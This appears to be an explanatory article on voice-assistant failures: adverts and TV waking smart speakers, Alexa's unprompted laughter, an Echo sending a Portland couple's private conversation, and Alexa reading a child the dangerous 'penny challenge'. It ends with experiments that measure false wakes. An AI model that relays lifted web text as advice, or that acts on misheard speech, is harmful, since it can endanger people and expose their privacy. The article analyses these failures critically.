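The Google commercial that Machado remembered set off devices by accident. It lasted a minute and contained "Okay Google" about half a dozen times, each time with a command such as "turn on the hall lights", according to HotHardware's *Triggered*. The actors were talking to devices in the story, but some viewers' devices also activated and replied, "Sorry. Something went wrong", as The Drum's *Google Super Bowl ad inadvertently triggers voice-activated Google Home speakers* (2017) reports. These devices may have recognised a command that they could not carry out, for instance because the house had no connected hall light.

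An episode of the cartoon *South Park* broadcast on 13 September 2017 had more lasting effects. In it, the character Cartman shouts commands at voice assistants. *Amazon Echo Owners Were Pranked by South Park* (Pullen, 2017) reports that viewers' devices set alarms and reminders and added items to shopping lists. Unlike purchases, these actions need no spoken "yes", so a device could complete them by itself, and an alarm could go off long after the programme had ended. Viewers posted videos of their devices responding, which are better evidence than the summarised complaints from San Diego. The Independent noted that nobody knew whether the writers had intended to set off viewers' devices.

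### The British ruling on cat food

Only one of these cases, in Britain, led to a formal inquiry. A commercial for Amazon's Echo Dot opened with a man's voice saying, "Alexa, re-order Purina cat food". Alexa replied that it had found the product and asked whether he wanted to buy it. A viewer who saw the commercial on 5 October 2017 complained to the Advertising Standards Authority, the advertising regulator, that their own Echo Dot had placed an order and that the line was socially irresponsible. The Drum's *Amazon TV ad dodges ASA ban* (2018) describes the case as the regulator's first ruling on a television advertisement that had accidentally activated a voice assistant.

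According to the ASA, Amazon replied that it marked its advertisements so that customers' devices would not respond to them, and that if the marking failed, it would automatically cancel the purchase unless the customer confirmed it. Amazon also confirmed that the complainant's device had an order for cat food from that day, which the customer had cancelled at once. Clearcast, which had cleared the commercial for broadcast, had relied on the same two assurances.

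The rule requires advertisers to show a sense of responsibility to the audience and to society. The regulator accepted that the commercial had caused the device to start an order despite Amazon's precautions. However, it did not uphold the complaint, because it decided that a purchase could not go through without the account owner's knowledge. An order would lapse if it was not confirmed.

This is the best-documented order from any of these broadcasts, because Amazon confirmed it against its own interest. But it seems to conflict with Amazon's statement after the San Diego broadcast that no order would go through without a "yes". This order was on the account, and Amazon said that it would have cancelled "and refunded" it if the customer had done nothing. Amazon may have changed the procedure, a re-order may have worked differently from a first purchase, or the device may have mistaken something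 for a "yes". The ruling does not settle this. It also relies on Amazon's word that the cancellation was automatic and mentions no test of it, although Amazon's other safeguard had just failed in the complainant's home.

The reasoning in the cat food case would not have cleared Burger King. A confirmation step protects the owner's money, but it does not stop a device from talking about hamburgers or setting an alarm. Amazon had also tried to keep its commercial from waking devices, whereas Burger King worked around Google's attempt to block its advertisement. A regulator judging the Whopper advertisement would have had to decide whether using somebody's device without permission is irresponsible in itself, which was not necessary in the cat food case.

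Advertisers seem not to have tried this again. Karsten Weide, an analyst at the research firm IDC, had told Conick that it would work only once because it was too intrusive. Amazon used acoustic fingerprinting to keep Alexa devices from responding to its 2018 Super Bowl commercial (Fortune, 2018). It advertised its newer assistant, Alexa+, at the Super Bowl in February 2026 (MediaPost, *Amazon Twists AI Phobia In Super Bowl Ad*), and there are no prominent reports that the commercial set off viewers' devices. The lack of such reports is only weak evidence that the problem has gone away, because a device waking during a commercial would be much less newsworthy now than it was in 2017.

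## Private conversations heard as commands

The broadcasts that set off smart speakers all contained a real wake word, but in 2018 Amazon attributed two other incidents to its devices mishearing people. In one, Echo speakers laughed for no apparent reason. In the other, an Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a couple's conversation at home and sent it to someone they knew.

### Unprompted laughter

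In early March 2018, Echo owners reported that their speakers had started laughing. Some heard the laugh after an unrelated command and others without asking for anything, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Says It Has Fixed Randomly Laughing Alexa Speakers* (2018). One owner, quoted by NPR (2018), said Alexa "did an evil laugh" after the third request to turn off lights that kept coming back on.

Amazon explained on 7 March that in rare circumstances Alexa could mistake other words for the command "Alexa, laugh" and laugh in response, according to The New York Times' *Amazon Knows Why Alexa Was Laughing at Its Customers* (2018). Amazon disabled that command, replaced it with "Alexa, can you laugh?" and made the device say "Sure, I can laugh" before laughing. Bloomberg reported that by late that day the company said the update was in place.

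The explanation fits the owner with the lights fairly well. That owner was talking to the device, which already seemed to be getting the commands wrong, and a clipped "lights off" begins and ends with the same sounds as "laugh". Other reports fit less well. A user quoted in Language Log's *Alexa laughs* heard the laugh without the chime that would have marked an accidental wake. Another, quoted by Fortune (2018), found no sign in the app that the device had heard a command, and thought the laugh was not the one Alexa normally produces. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon confirms Alexa is randomly laughing at Echo users* (2018) pointed out that Amazon had not explained the laughs that came without a voice prompt. Some of those owners may not have noticed a remark that sounded like a command. But if the laugh was a different one and the app showed no command, something else must have caused it.

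Echo speakers can also make strange noises for reasons other than misheard speech. McNeal (2026), in *Amazon Alexa won't stop saying 'lalala' and users are creeped out*, describes devices that repeated "la" for several minutes, and others that had made guttural sounds a couple of months earlier. PCWPlus' *Percekig csak lalalázott az Alexa, az Amazon már javítja a hibát* reports that Amazon then confirmed the repetition was a bug affecting a small share of Alexa+ users. One affected user had been chatting with the assistant about designing a Star Trek-inspired area in the virtual world Second Life, and nobody suggested that the device had misheard a request to say "la".

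### Why a longer phrase is harder to mishear

Amazon said only that the new phrase, "can you laugh", was "less likely to have false positives". The likely reason is that it is longer. "Laugh" is a single short syllable that sounds like many other words, such as "half", "love" and "off", and a cough or the end of a sentence might also be mistaken for it. To be mistaken for "can you laugh", the same sound would have to come directly after two others that resemble "can" and "you".

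If one in 1,000 snippets of stray speech after a wake could pass for "laugh", and one in 100 of those also had something like "can you" before it (both numbers are invented), the assistant would mistakenly hear the longer phrase once in 100,000 snippets. The real gain is probably smaller, because people very often begin requests with "can you", so a request like "Alexa, can you turn the lights off?" already contains two of the three words.

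Like a higher wake-word threshold, the change to a longer phrase makes the device miss some real requests, since anyone who says the old "Alexa, laugh" no longer gets a laugh. That hardly matters for a joke, but few people would put up with a longer phrase for turning off the lights. The change also doesn't prevent false wakes, because it affects only how the device responds to the words after the wake word.

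The spoken "Sure, I can laugh" does not prevent the mistake either. It makes the laugh less eerie, but only if people in the room hear it and realize that the device has taken something they said as a request.

### The Portland recording

In May 2018 the Seattle television station KIRO 7 interviewed a Portland woman, identified only as Danielle, who had Amazon devices in every room to control the heating, lights and security system. Two weeks earlier, one of her husband's employees in Seattle had received a recording from inside their house and phoned to tell them to unplug all the devices. Her husband did not believe the employee until he mentioned that the couple had been talking about hardwood floors.

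Amazon at first told KIRO 7 only that this was "an extremely rare occurrence". It then said in a statement that a chain of mishearings had caused the recording.

The chain began when a word in the conversation sounded like "Alexa" and woke the Echo. Amazon did not say which word. If cloud verification was working, both the model on the device and the larger one on Amazon's servers accepted the word as "Alexa".

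The system then interpreted the next part of the conversation as a "send message" request. With Alexa's messaging feature, BuzzFeed explains, a user could say "Alexa, send a message to John" and have a voice recording appear in John's Alexa app. The Portland request had no recipient, so, according to Amazon, the Echo said aloud, "To whom?"

This question gave the device another chance to mishear the couple. In a letter to Senators Jeff Flake and Chris Coons, who had demanded an explanation, Amazon (2018) wrote that when a request needs more information, the device starts streaming sound again so that the customer can answer. The device could therefore mistake the couple's continued talk about their floors for an answer, without either of them saying anything like "Alexa" again.

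The system matched something they said to a name in their contacts. According to BuzzFeed, customers had to import their whole address book to use the feature, which is how an employee in Seattle got on the list. A longer list also makes it more likely that stray words will sound like one of the names.

Finally the Echo asked, "[contact name], right?", and the system interpreted more of the conversation as "right" and sent the message. Hearing "right" was probably the easiest of the mistakes to make, because people say it to each other all the time.

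According to Amazon's statement, the device misheard conversation four times, as the wake word, a request, a name and a confirmation. WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple's conversation*, a report from NPR, counts "at least five" mishearings, which would be correct if the failed cloud check counts separately. The statement leaves out when the device recorded the message and whether it asked for one.

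### The questions nobody heard

Danielle told KIRO 7 that the device did not say aloud that it was preparing to send anything. Amazon said it asked two questions aloud. Ars Technica noted that the company did not explain how the owners could have missed them.

Both accounts could be true. In *The story behind the Echo eavesdropping story*, Moren suspects that the Echo asking the questions was in another room or had its volume turned down. Moren had two Echoes in a fairly small apartment, and the wrong one often responded. Danielle's house had more devices, so the same thing could easily have happened there. Distance would also make mishearing more likely. But the Echo can't have been very far away, because the recording was clear enough for the employee to make out what the conversation was about.

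This is still a guess, and the Portland couple were not the only people to say they had no warning. Rob Signore of Cary, North Carolina, told a local station that an Echo had sent a 20-second recording of a humorous conversation to his insurance agent without verifying that he wanted to send it. Amazon said at the time that it had received no similar complaints, according to WRAL TechWire. WHYY dates this case to 2017, a year before the Portland case. Both households may have missed the Echo's questions, or the device may not always have asked them.

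### Rare in one house, expected among millions

Amazon called the chain of mistakes in Portland unlikely, and for any one household it was. Its probability is the probability of the first mistake, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If the mistakes are independent, meaning that one does not change the probability of the next, their ordinary rates can be multiplied together.

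All the numbers in the table are invented to show the arithmetic. In this example, each household has 50 false wakes a year that get past the cloud check.

| | Independent mistakes | Linked mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Talk after a false wake passes for "send message" | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Talk after "To whom?" passes for a contact's name | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Talk after the second question passes for "right" | 1 in 20 | 1 in 4 |
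| Whole chain, per false wake | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 400,000 |
| Whole chain, per household per year | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Expected cases a year in 10 million households | 25 | 1,250 |

If the mistakes were independent, a household would wait 400,000 years on average for one unwanted message. Ten million such households would together produce about 25 a year, and a year with none would be extremely unlikely. The manufacturer should therefore expect it to happen to somebody, even though a family it happens to is right to find it incredible.

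The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because they all come from the same conversation in the same room. An Echo that is too far away to pick up the first sentence clearly is also too far away for the second. People who hear "To whom?" will usually tell the device to stop, so the chain mostly continues in homes where nobody heard the question, and those people will probably miss the next question too. They also keep talking, and the device can mistake their words for answers. The software may also be more likely to interpret a mumble as a name when it has just asked for one. The right-hand column assumes that the last two mistakes become more likely once the earlier ones have happened. This makes the chain 50 times more common, though still rare in any one house.

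Amazon told the senators that it knew of fewer than ten complaints about Alexa mistaking a conversation for a request to send a message, and that customers talked to Alexa billions of times a month. These figures do not give the rate of such messages, which start with a false wake rather than a request, and Amazon's letter does not include the number of false wakes. Complaints also come only from people who find out that a message was sent. Danielle and Signore found out because the person who received the recording phoned them, but other recipients may have ignored a puzzling message or not mentioned it.

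### How far to trust Amazon's account

Both explanations come from Amazon, whose product had failed. Amazon published a few sentences about the laughter and cited no records. The Portland account is better supported, because Amazon confirmed to Ars Technica that it came from the device's logs. Amazon repeated that account two months later in the letter to the senators, which a vice president signed. The letter added no evidence by repeating the account, but a company has more to lose by misleading the Senate than by misleading a reporter.

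No outsider is known to have examined those logs. Amazon points out in its letter that customers can play back their own recordings, so the family could have listened for the word that woke the Echo. Press reports do not mention that they did. The recordings might have shown whether one of them really said "right", but probably not whether anyone in the house could hear the Echo's questions. Even the complete logs may show only that the Echo played them.

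Danielle told KIRO 7 that an Alexa engineer apologised to her by phone about 15 times in half an hour, explained that the device "just guessed what we were saying", and said that the logs showed exactly what she had described. If she had told Amazon that there was no warning, the engineer's statement about the logs is hard to reconcile with Alexa having asked two questions aloud. But this is her recollection of the call, and the engineer may have meant only that the logs showed the message being sent.

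Amazon had little reason to invent its damaging admission that an Echo woke by mistake and sent someone a private conversation without being asked. The employee's recording confirms that the message was sent. It is less certain that the Echo asked the two questions aloud, because that would make the product look more careful than it seemed to the family, and only Amazon's logs support it.

### Why these are recognition errors

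If Amazon's account of the Portland case is right, the couple were talking to each other and nobody said the wake word. That would make the incident a recognition error, and the device continued to mishear them after it woke. The couple were entitled to give it commands, since the device and the contact list were theirs, but they did not want to send a message.

On Amazon's explanation, the device misheard what people said each time it laughed, though not always the same part. The owner trying to control the lights presumably said the wake word, was addressing the device and was entitled to, so the error was in the command that followed. Where stray conversation set off the laugh, the device must have misheard the wake word too, unless somebody happened to mention Alexa.

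In 2016, NPR's radio programme *Morning Edition* ran a story about the Echo that included the words "Alexa, turn on CNN. Set the temperature to 70 degrees." According to WHYY, this reset a listener's thermostat. Those devices recognised the words correctly, whereas in Portland better speech recognition would have stopped the sequence of events at the first word.

The system may have heard one word in the Portland chain correctly. If one of the couple did say "right", the system's mistake was to treat the word as an answer, which on its own would be literal treatment. But it was listening for an answer only because of the earlier errors, so the case as a whole still belongs with the "Alexis" example.

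VentureBeat reports that Flake and Coons worried the device had "performed precisely how it was designed" and expected more cases like it. The Echo could work as designed and still mishear people. Amazon had designed it to accept any voice as an answer to its questions, so a few misheard words were enough for it to send a private conversation to Seattle.

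## Alexa's "penny challenge" answer in 2021

In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl made a request to her Echo, unlike the Portland couple, who never spoke to theirs. The device recognized every word correctly but responded by suggesting something that could have killed her.

### The request, the reply and the web page

On Sunday 26 December, Kristin Livdahl posted on Twitter about the answer Alexa had just given her daughter, with a screenshot from the Alexa app. The two had been doing exercises from a physical education teacher on YouTube, such as lying down and rolling over with a shoe on one foot. The weather was bad, and Livdahl wrote in a post quoted by NBC DFW, "She just wanted another one." Livdahl already used Alexa to get the children to try physical challenges, such as balancing a broomstick on their hands, according to ABC13's *Mom* (2021).

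In the screenshot, the request is "Tell me a challenge to do". The reply began "Here's something I found on the web", credited the site ourcommunitynow.com, and described the "penny challenge", a stunt with a coin and a half-inserted plug that had spread on TikTok in 2020. The stunt can cause electric shocks and fires. CTV News' *Alexa 'error' fixed after girl told to stick penny in socket for a 'challenge'* reports that Livdahl was in the room and yelled "No Alexa, no!" The girl did not try the stunt and said she was too smart to do it.

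This is better evidence than anything from San Diego, because the app's record shows both what the device heard and what it answered. Amazon did not dispute the record and called the answer an "error". According to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon releases update after Alexa issues dangerous 'challenge' to child* (2021), Amazon's customer support replied to Livdahl within hours, and by late Monday she wrote that the answer seemed to be fixed. Amazon told reporters that it had taken "swift action" but did not say what it had done. A later statement in The Hill's *Amazon updates AI after Alexa tells 10-year-old to try 'penny challenge'* added only that Amazon would "continue to advance" its systems, and the company published no technical account.

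The web page Alexa quoted was a warning to parents. 9to5Mac's *Amazon responds after Alexa encourages dangerous penny challenge* traced the words to an article headed "Watch Out, Parents—the Viral 'Outlet Challenge' Has Kids Doing the Unthinkable!" Alexa had read out one sentence of it. The next sentence says that the sparks are meant to bring internet fame, and is followed by "(Obviously, do NOT attempt this!)". Some early reports don't say whether the page was a warning, because CNBC had been unable to find out how the site covered the stunt. The Independent's *Why Amazon Alexa told a 10-year-old to do a deadly challenge* reports that the site, Our Community Now, later wrote that its article had called the challenge "stupid" and "disturbing", and that Alexa took the description "without proper context of the situation". According to Fatherly's *Alexa Told A Kid To Stick A Penny in a Live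 Plug*, the article is apparently no longer on the site, so only the passages that reporters copied remain.

### How a web answer is made

Alexa has its own answers to some requests, such as those about the weather, and searches the web when it has none, according to XDA Developers' *Amazon Alexa's web search results told a child to play with a power outlet*. Amazon has not published how Alexa got from the search to the spoken answer in this case. *In Situ Answer Sentence Selection at Web-scale* (Zhang, Vu and Moschitti, 2022), a paper on web answers in general that came out of Amazon's Alexa research group the following month, is the closest description.

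In the standard design they describe, the system first retrieves pages or passages that seem relevant to the question. It ranks them and splits them into candidate answers, usually single sentences. Then it scores each candidate and returns the highest-scoring one, which a voice assistant reads aloud.

A warning can easily get lost when a system scores possible answers. The standard method scores each candidate sentence using only that sentence and the question. Zhang and colleagues object that this "completely ignores" the meaning of the passage that the sentence came from. A line saying "do NOT attempt this" therefore cannot lower the score of a sentence two places earlier, and the headline cannot affect that score either.

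Their own method gives the model the question and all the sentences of a passage at once, and the model assigns the sentences probabilities that add up to 1. In their experiments, this raised the share of questions for which a correct sentence ranked first from 48.86% to 55.37%. *Question-Context Alignment and Answer-Context Dependencies for Effective Answer Sentence Selection* (Nguyen, KC and colleagues, 2023), also partly from Amazon, goes further and models how the sentences around a candidate relate to the question.

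More context should help such a system choose a better sentence. But it still returns only one sentence, so it would not read out a warning next to that sentence, even if the model had used the warning as context. The people who labelled the data for Zhang and colleagues judged whether each sentence answered the question correctly, sufficiently and directly, but their criteria did not include danger.

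A much cruder method also works fairly well. *A Study on Efficiency, Accuracy and Document Structure for Answer Sentence Selection* (2020) reports that a strong baseline is to count the words a sentence shares with the question, and to take the earlier sentence if two are tied. Here is that rule applied to the six words of "Tell me a challenge to do":

| Text on the page | Words shared with the request | Score |
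|---|---|---|
| The headline | challenge | 1 |
| The sentence that Alexa read out | a, challenge, to | 3 |
| The sentence about sparks and fame | to | 1 |
| "Obviously, do NOT attempt this!" | do | 1 |

The dangerous sentence scores highest by a clear margin, and the warning scores its one point for the "do" in "do NOT". Amazon probably didn't use a rule this simple, and the result depends on counting common words such as "a" and "to". If the rule skipped them, the headline would tie with the dangerous sentence and be chosen because it comes first.

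### Matching, extraction or a missing check

9to5Mac thought the mistake understandable for a computer trained to recognise keywords. Alexa's later behaviour gives this explanation some support. After the fix, the writer's device answered similar requests with a game add-on called "Fortnite Challenge Roulette" and a definition of "challenge". Both answers would be fairly unhelpful to a bored child and look like matches on the word "challenge".

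It was not wrong to search for the word "challenge", since the girl did want one. But matching that word explains at most how the article came up, not why Alexa chose it over, say, a page of indoor exercises that matched just as well. XDA Developers could not see why Alexa had chosen this article, which dated from January 2020. Alexa reportedly used Microsoft's search engine Bing, but a Bing search for the girl's request put other pages at the top.

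The explanation that Alexa took text from the article without its context has much stronger support, because anyone can compare the reply with the article and see that Alexa read out the description of the challenge but stopped before the warning.

Amazon later admitted to this kind of failure in other answers. In October 2024 Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found that Alexa was stating debunked claims as facts and naming fact checkers as the source. Alexa told one user that a research facility in Alaska had generated the recent Northern Lights. Full Fact's articles put the claim in one box and the verdict in another, and Alexa had apparently read out only the claim. Google Assistant made the same mistake once. After a second round of tests, Amazon said its answers "were pulled out of context from their sources", according to Full Fact's *Amazon's Alexa has been giving more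 incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024). Alexa's software may have changed a good deal between 2021 and 2024, so this is only indirect evidence about the penny challenge answer. Still, another misleading answer in the same tests opened with "Here's something I found on the web", as the penny challenge answer had.

The repairs also suggest that Amazon had left the method of extraction in place. When XDA Developers repeated the girl's request, Alexa gave a generic error message. The Independent explains that in such cases Amazon removes particular questions from the database of responses Alexa can give. In 2024 the questions in Full Fact's first report soon stopped producing false answers, but later that month different questions produced new ones. (The newer Alexa+ rejected every false claim in a NewsGuard test, The Decoder reports.)

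Yet reading out more of the article would hardly have been a good answer. A girl who wanted a game would have heard how to do the stunt and then been told not to. A check for physical danger should have rejected the sentence, and probably the whole page. Either Alexa had no such check or it failed, and nobody outside Amazon can tell which.

Such a check is harder to build than it sounds. *Mitigating Covertly Unsafe Text within Natural Language Systems* (Mei, Kabir and colleagues, 2022) begins with almost the same case, in which a child asks a device for a fun challenge and gets a harmful one from the internet. The paper calls such text covertly unsafe because it contains no violent language but will probably hurt anyone who follows it. A filter that looks for words like "punch" will miss it, since recognising the danger takes some knowledge of the world, in this case of electricity. Gary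 Marcus, an AI researcher, similarly told CNBC at the time that the incident was a sign that AI systems still lacked common sense. The paper also suggests a remedy that needs less knowledge, which is to check where the text came from. For the penny challenge, the source's headline would have been enough to reveal the danger.

A check for a child's voice would probably have mattered less. Alexa has an optional children's mode, but XDA Developers doubted that Amazon vetted all the answers in it, and the press reports do not mention whether the family had it on. The stunt is also dangerous for adults, and a check that protected only children would still have let Alexa suggest it to them. Age does affect how likely someone is to follow bad advice. Annotators for *SafeText* (2022), a benchmark of physically dangerous advice, judged whether a child would have the common sense to avoid each instruction.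 Livdahl's daughter had the sense to avoid the challenge, but a younger child might not have.

The evidence suggests that extraction removed the warning and that no adequate check for danger followed. The literal match on "challenge" may have helped bring up the article, but it can't explain the missing warning.

### Was this literal treatment?

Livdahl's post says that her daughter "just asked Alexa on our Echo for a challenge", so the girl was certainly addressing the device and presumably said the wake word. Android Police wrote instead that Alexa "overheard" her, which would make the case look more like Portland. The girl also had standing, because asking for a game costs nobody money and her mother was in the room and used Alexa for the same purpose. The answer is no only for the fourth question, because she wanted something like the exercise with the shoe.

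By elimination, this case counts as literal treatment, but the label fits awkwardly. Taking people literally usually means doing exactly what their words say when they meant something else. For example, Burger King's actor asked what the Whopper was, and the devices told him. The girl's words did not ask for anything dangerous. Even someone who took them at face value, with no sense of what children mean, could have suggested touching her toes or doing star jumps, which would have satisfied her request just as literally as the stunt.

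The order for more dog food was also vague, but the 15-kilo sack matched the request. A request for "a challenge to do" leaves nearly all the content to the system, so its wording explains very little of what went wrong. The girl could have asked for a *safe* challenge, but no one should have to specify that. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 160* classifies the case as exposure to toxic content, which at least places the fault in the answer. But "toxic" is too harsh a word for the article, which was sound before Alexa took one sentence out of context. In the Google Home case, the Wikipedia text about the Whopper had been altered, so the page itself was wrong.

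"Literal" better describes how Alexa handled the article. The sentence is phrased as an instruction, but the writer was reporting what children were being dared to do, much as Patton was quoting Brooke. Alexa treated the quotation as advice and passed it on.

Alexa made the error worse by naming its source, because "According to ourcommunitynow.com" credited the site with a suggestion that it had told readers not to follow. Celine Isabelle B Samson of VERA Files, one of the fact-checking groups that Alexa misquoted in 2024, told Full Fact that such an error "makes us sound like purveyors of disinformation".

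## Experiments that play television to smart speakers

The cases so far became known because somebody noticed what a device had done and complained, so they show that such mistakes can happen but not how often. In 2019 and 2020, two research teams measured the frequency by playing hundreds of hours of television and other speech to smart speakers and recording when the devices woke up. Both teams counted only false wakes, in which nobody on the recording had said the wake word. Their totals therefore cover the kind of mistake that began the Portland case, but not the kind that began the dollhouse complaints in San Diego.

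### Twelve series in a cabinet

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of Netflix to seven speakers: a Google Home Mini, an Apple HomePod, four Echo Dots and a Harman Kardon Invoke, which ran Microsoft's assistant Cortana. The material came from twelve series, including *Gilmore Girls*, *The West Wing* and *Narcos*, and contained just over a million words. The team played all of it twice in Boston in November 2019 and twice in London in January 2020. The London tests did not include the Invoke because its maker did not sell it in Britain. The team tested the Echo Dots, two second-generation and two third-generation, with each of Amazon's four wake words.

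The researchers chose television because a series has many actors, and its captions show what they were saying when a device activated. Volunteers reading from scripts would have taken too long and provided too few voices, and an audiobook usually has only one narrator.

The speakers stood in a soundproofed cabinet, next to ordinary loudspeakers that played the episodes at about the volume of a casual conversation. A camera filmed the speakers to record when their lights came on. The team also checked the activation logs that Amazon and Google let customers see, and looked for bursts of network traffic that resembled uploaded speech. For the Amazon and Google devices, the camera footage and the logs matched for at least 96% of the false wakes. Network traffic was less reliable, and it was useless for the HomePod, whose background traffic had higher peaks than some of its uploads. Four false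 wakes showed up on camera but not in the logs, and in three of them the device seemed to have sent audio. Dubois and colleagues considered this too rare to suggest a significant risk of secret recording.

In Boston, the Invoke had 54 false wakes, the second-generation Echo Dot had 53 when its wake word was "Echo", and the HomePod had 51. Echo Dots that listened for "Alexa" had fewer. With each of the four wake words, the newer Echo Dot's highest false-wake rate on any series was lower than the older one's.

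Most false wakes were short. Half of the HomePod's lasted 4 seconds or more, judging by its light, and one in ten lasted at least 10 seconds. In its summary of the results, the Dubois team also mentions rare false wakes of up to 43 seconds, which it treats as outliers because each happened in only one round. Ahmed, Shumailov and colleagues, in *Towards More Robust Keyword Spotting for Voice Assistants*, later measured accidental activations that uploaded up to a minute of speech. One activation that long probably matters more for privacy than a dozen that end after two seconds.

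### What "0.95 per hour" refers to

The best-known figure from the Boston and London experiments, 0.95 false wakes per hour, is the highest rate for any one combination of device, wake word and series. It comes from a second-generation Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" during *Riverdale*. The experimenters played about 11 hours of that series, so the rate is based on only about ten false wakes. Ahmed and colleagues repeat it as if it were a general rate. The experimenters' web page attributes it to the Google Home Mini and *The West Wing*, probably by mistake, because their paper gives the Home Mini's highest rate as 0.60 per hour, on *The Big Bang Theory*.

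Over all twelve series, the highest rates of false wakes were 0.40 per hour for the Invoke and for the older Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo", and 0.38 for the HomePod. These rates are probably too high as estimates of how often a device wakes, because they divide by the length of the material, which the team played twice. The Invoke's 54 false wakes are 54 different moments in 134 hours of material, and the team counted each moment once whether it woke the device in one round or in both. Over the full 268 hours of playback, the Invoke therefore woke between 0.20 times per hour, if no moment woke it twice, and 0.40 times, if every moment did. The true rate is probably nearer 0.20, since most false wakes did not repeat. At about that rate, a speaker beside a television that runs for four hours a day would wake by mistake about once a day.

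Early press reports said the speakers activated by mistake up to 19 times a day. That figure comes from the team's preliminary findings, which covered 125 hours of material and counted a day as 24 hours of continuous television. The team replaced those findings in July 2020 after improving its analysis.

The amount of talk in a series affected how often it woke the devices. *The West Wing*, with 145 words a minute, caused the most false wakes per hour across all devices and wake words combined. *Narcos* has about half as many words a minute but caused the most false wakes per word, many of them during Spanish dialogue. In other series, mumbled lines and heavy accents also seemed to cause false wakes. Dubois and colleagues infer that people who speak unclear English, or who stand far from the device, may wake it by mistake more often.

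### Eleven speakers and thirteen days of sound

Schönherr and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 11 speakers from eight manufacturers. Three of the speakers listened for Chinese wake words and one for a German wake word. The researchers mainly played 13 English samples of about 24 hours each: five television series, four American newscasts, three collections of recorded speech that engineers use to train speech recognisers, and one set of recordings from dinner parties.

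The smart speakers stood about a metre from a loudspeaker in a soundproof chamber, with a light sensor taped over each one's indicator. Every so often the loudspeaker played each wake word followed by "Stop". This confirmed that the devices still responded, and it ended anything a false wake might have started, such as a song or a joke.

The team played every sample twice and noted when a light came on. It then replayed a ten-second clip of each suspected trigger ten times. Two people independently reviewed a recording of each trigger and threw out any case in which somebody had said the wake word or a related word. They counted "Alexander" as related to "Alexa", which makes this second study slightly stricter about what it includes than the one by Dubois and colleagues, who would have counted waking to "Alexandria" as a false wake.

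These are the false wakes for the seven English wake words:

| Wake word | Series (120 hours) | News (96 hours) | Other speech (96 hours) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 94 | 44 | 60 | 198 |
| Alexa | 31 | 22 | 47 | 100 |
| Computer | 31 | 9 | 40 | 80 |
| Amazon | 38 | 12 | 17 | 67 |
| Echo | 18 | 4 | 21 | 43 |
| OK Google | 3 | 2 | 18 | 23 |
| Hey Siri | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |

Some totals are a little lower in the text of the paper, such as 197 for "Cortana" and 57 for "Amazon". The differences exactly match the false wakes from the dinner parties, which the text evidently leaves out. There is a larger discrepancy in the number of triggers the team released. The 2020 version of the paper gives more than 1,000, while the journal version, *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers* (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, 2022), gives more than 350 verified ones.

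Many of the false triggers sound like the wake words. "A lesson" passed for "Alexa", "commuter" for "Computer", "OK, cool" for "OK Google" and "Montana" for "Cortana". In an episode of *Modern Family*, "Hey Jerry" woke the HomePod. Dubois and colleagues found similar pairs, such as "I'm sorry" for "Hey Siri" and "head coach" for "Echo". Some triggers were not speech. A ringing telephone in *New Girl* set off the "Amazon" device, and a car horn in *The Simpsons* set off the "Alexa" device. But these were exceptions, and about six hours of recorded noise without speech or music woke none of the devices.

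A wake word that works well in one language can be a poor choice in another. Schönherr and colleagues found that German devices confused "Am Sonntag" ("on Sunday"), a phrase used in weather forecasts, with "Amazon". "Echo" sounds like the Chinese for "big brother". They saw no notable difference between male and female voices.

### How many passed the cloud check

A false wake usually does more damage if the larger model on the company's servers also accepts it. Schönherr and colleagues estimated how often this happened from how long the device's light stayed on. They assumed that the servers had rejected the wake word if the light went off within two seconds, and had accepted it if the light stayed on longer or the device answered. By this measure, the servers accepted roughly half of the false wakes, though the share varied with the wake word.

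Cortana was the exception, as only 8 of its 197 false wakes passed the cloud check. Its speaker, the Invoke, lit up about twice as often as the Echo Dot that listened for "Alexa", but it probably went on to process speech much less often, since about 50 of Alexa's false wakes would have passed if half of them did. Microsoft seems to have paired a very permissive model on the device with a strict one in the cloud.

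The two-second rule is a rule of thumb, though the two reviewers agreed closely when they applied it. Results could also vary each time the same audio was played. The team's published examples include two phrases from *Game of Thrones*: "a letter", which both of Amazon's models accepted as the wake word, and "we like some privacy", which only the first model accepted.

### Where the two studies disagree

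Schönherr and colleagues write that the other team's work confirms their results. It does confirm that all the major speakers wake by mistake, and the Invoke did so most often in both studies, but the rest of the ranking differs a good deal.

The two studies differ most clearly on the HomePod. It had 51 false wakes in 134 hours of television in Boston, but only 2 in 120 hours in the study by Schönherr and colleagues, where it seemed the most robust English device. One likely reason is that Schönherr and colleagues replayed each suspected trigger ten times and presumably dropped it if it failed every time, and the HomePod's triggers were hard to reproduce. The replays cannot explain the whole gap, because about nine of the HomePod's 51 false wakes in Boston recurred in more than three-quarters of the rounds and should easily have survived ten replays. The teams also played different series,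 and Apple may have changed the HomePod's software between the studies.

"Echo" was among the worst wake words in the Boston study and the best of Amazon's four in the study by Schönherr and colleagues. The difference may be partly due to hardware, since the Boston result came from a second-generation Echo Dot and Schönherr and colleagues used only the third generation. Neither ranking is a reliable guide to which wake word a household should choose.

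### The same scene, played again

The two studies' findings also seem to conflict on whether a false wake will happen again. In February 2020, Dubois and colleagues replayed each Boston trigger ten more times, with 20 seconds of the episode on either side. A service outage limited the Invoke to two extra rounds, which they had run in December. On every device, most false wakes occurred in less than a quarter of the rounds. The Home Mini was the most consistent, but only about a fifth of its false wakes occurred in more than three-quarters of the rounds. The London and Boston devices had almost no triggers in common, with at most five for the Home Mini and none for most of the Amazon devices. By contrast, Schönherr and colleagues found that about 75% of the triggers for Amazon and Google speakers worked in at least four of ten replays.

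A device can respond differently each time the same scene is played, because the loudspeaker, the air and the microphone change the signal slightly. These changes are enough to move a sound that scores close to the wake threshold above or below it.

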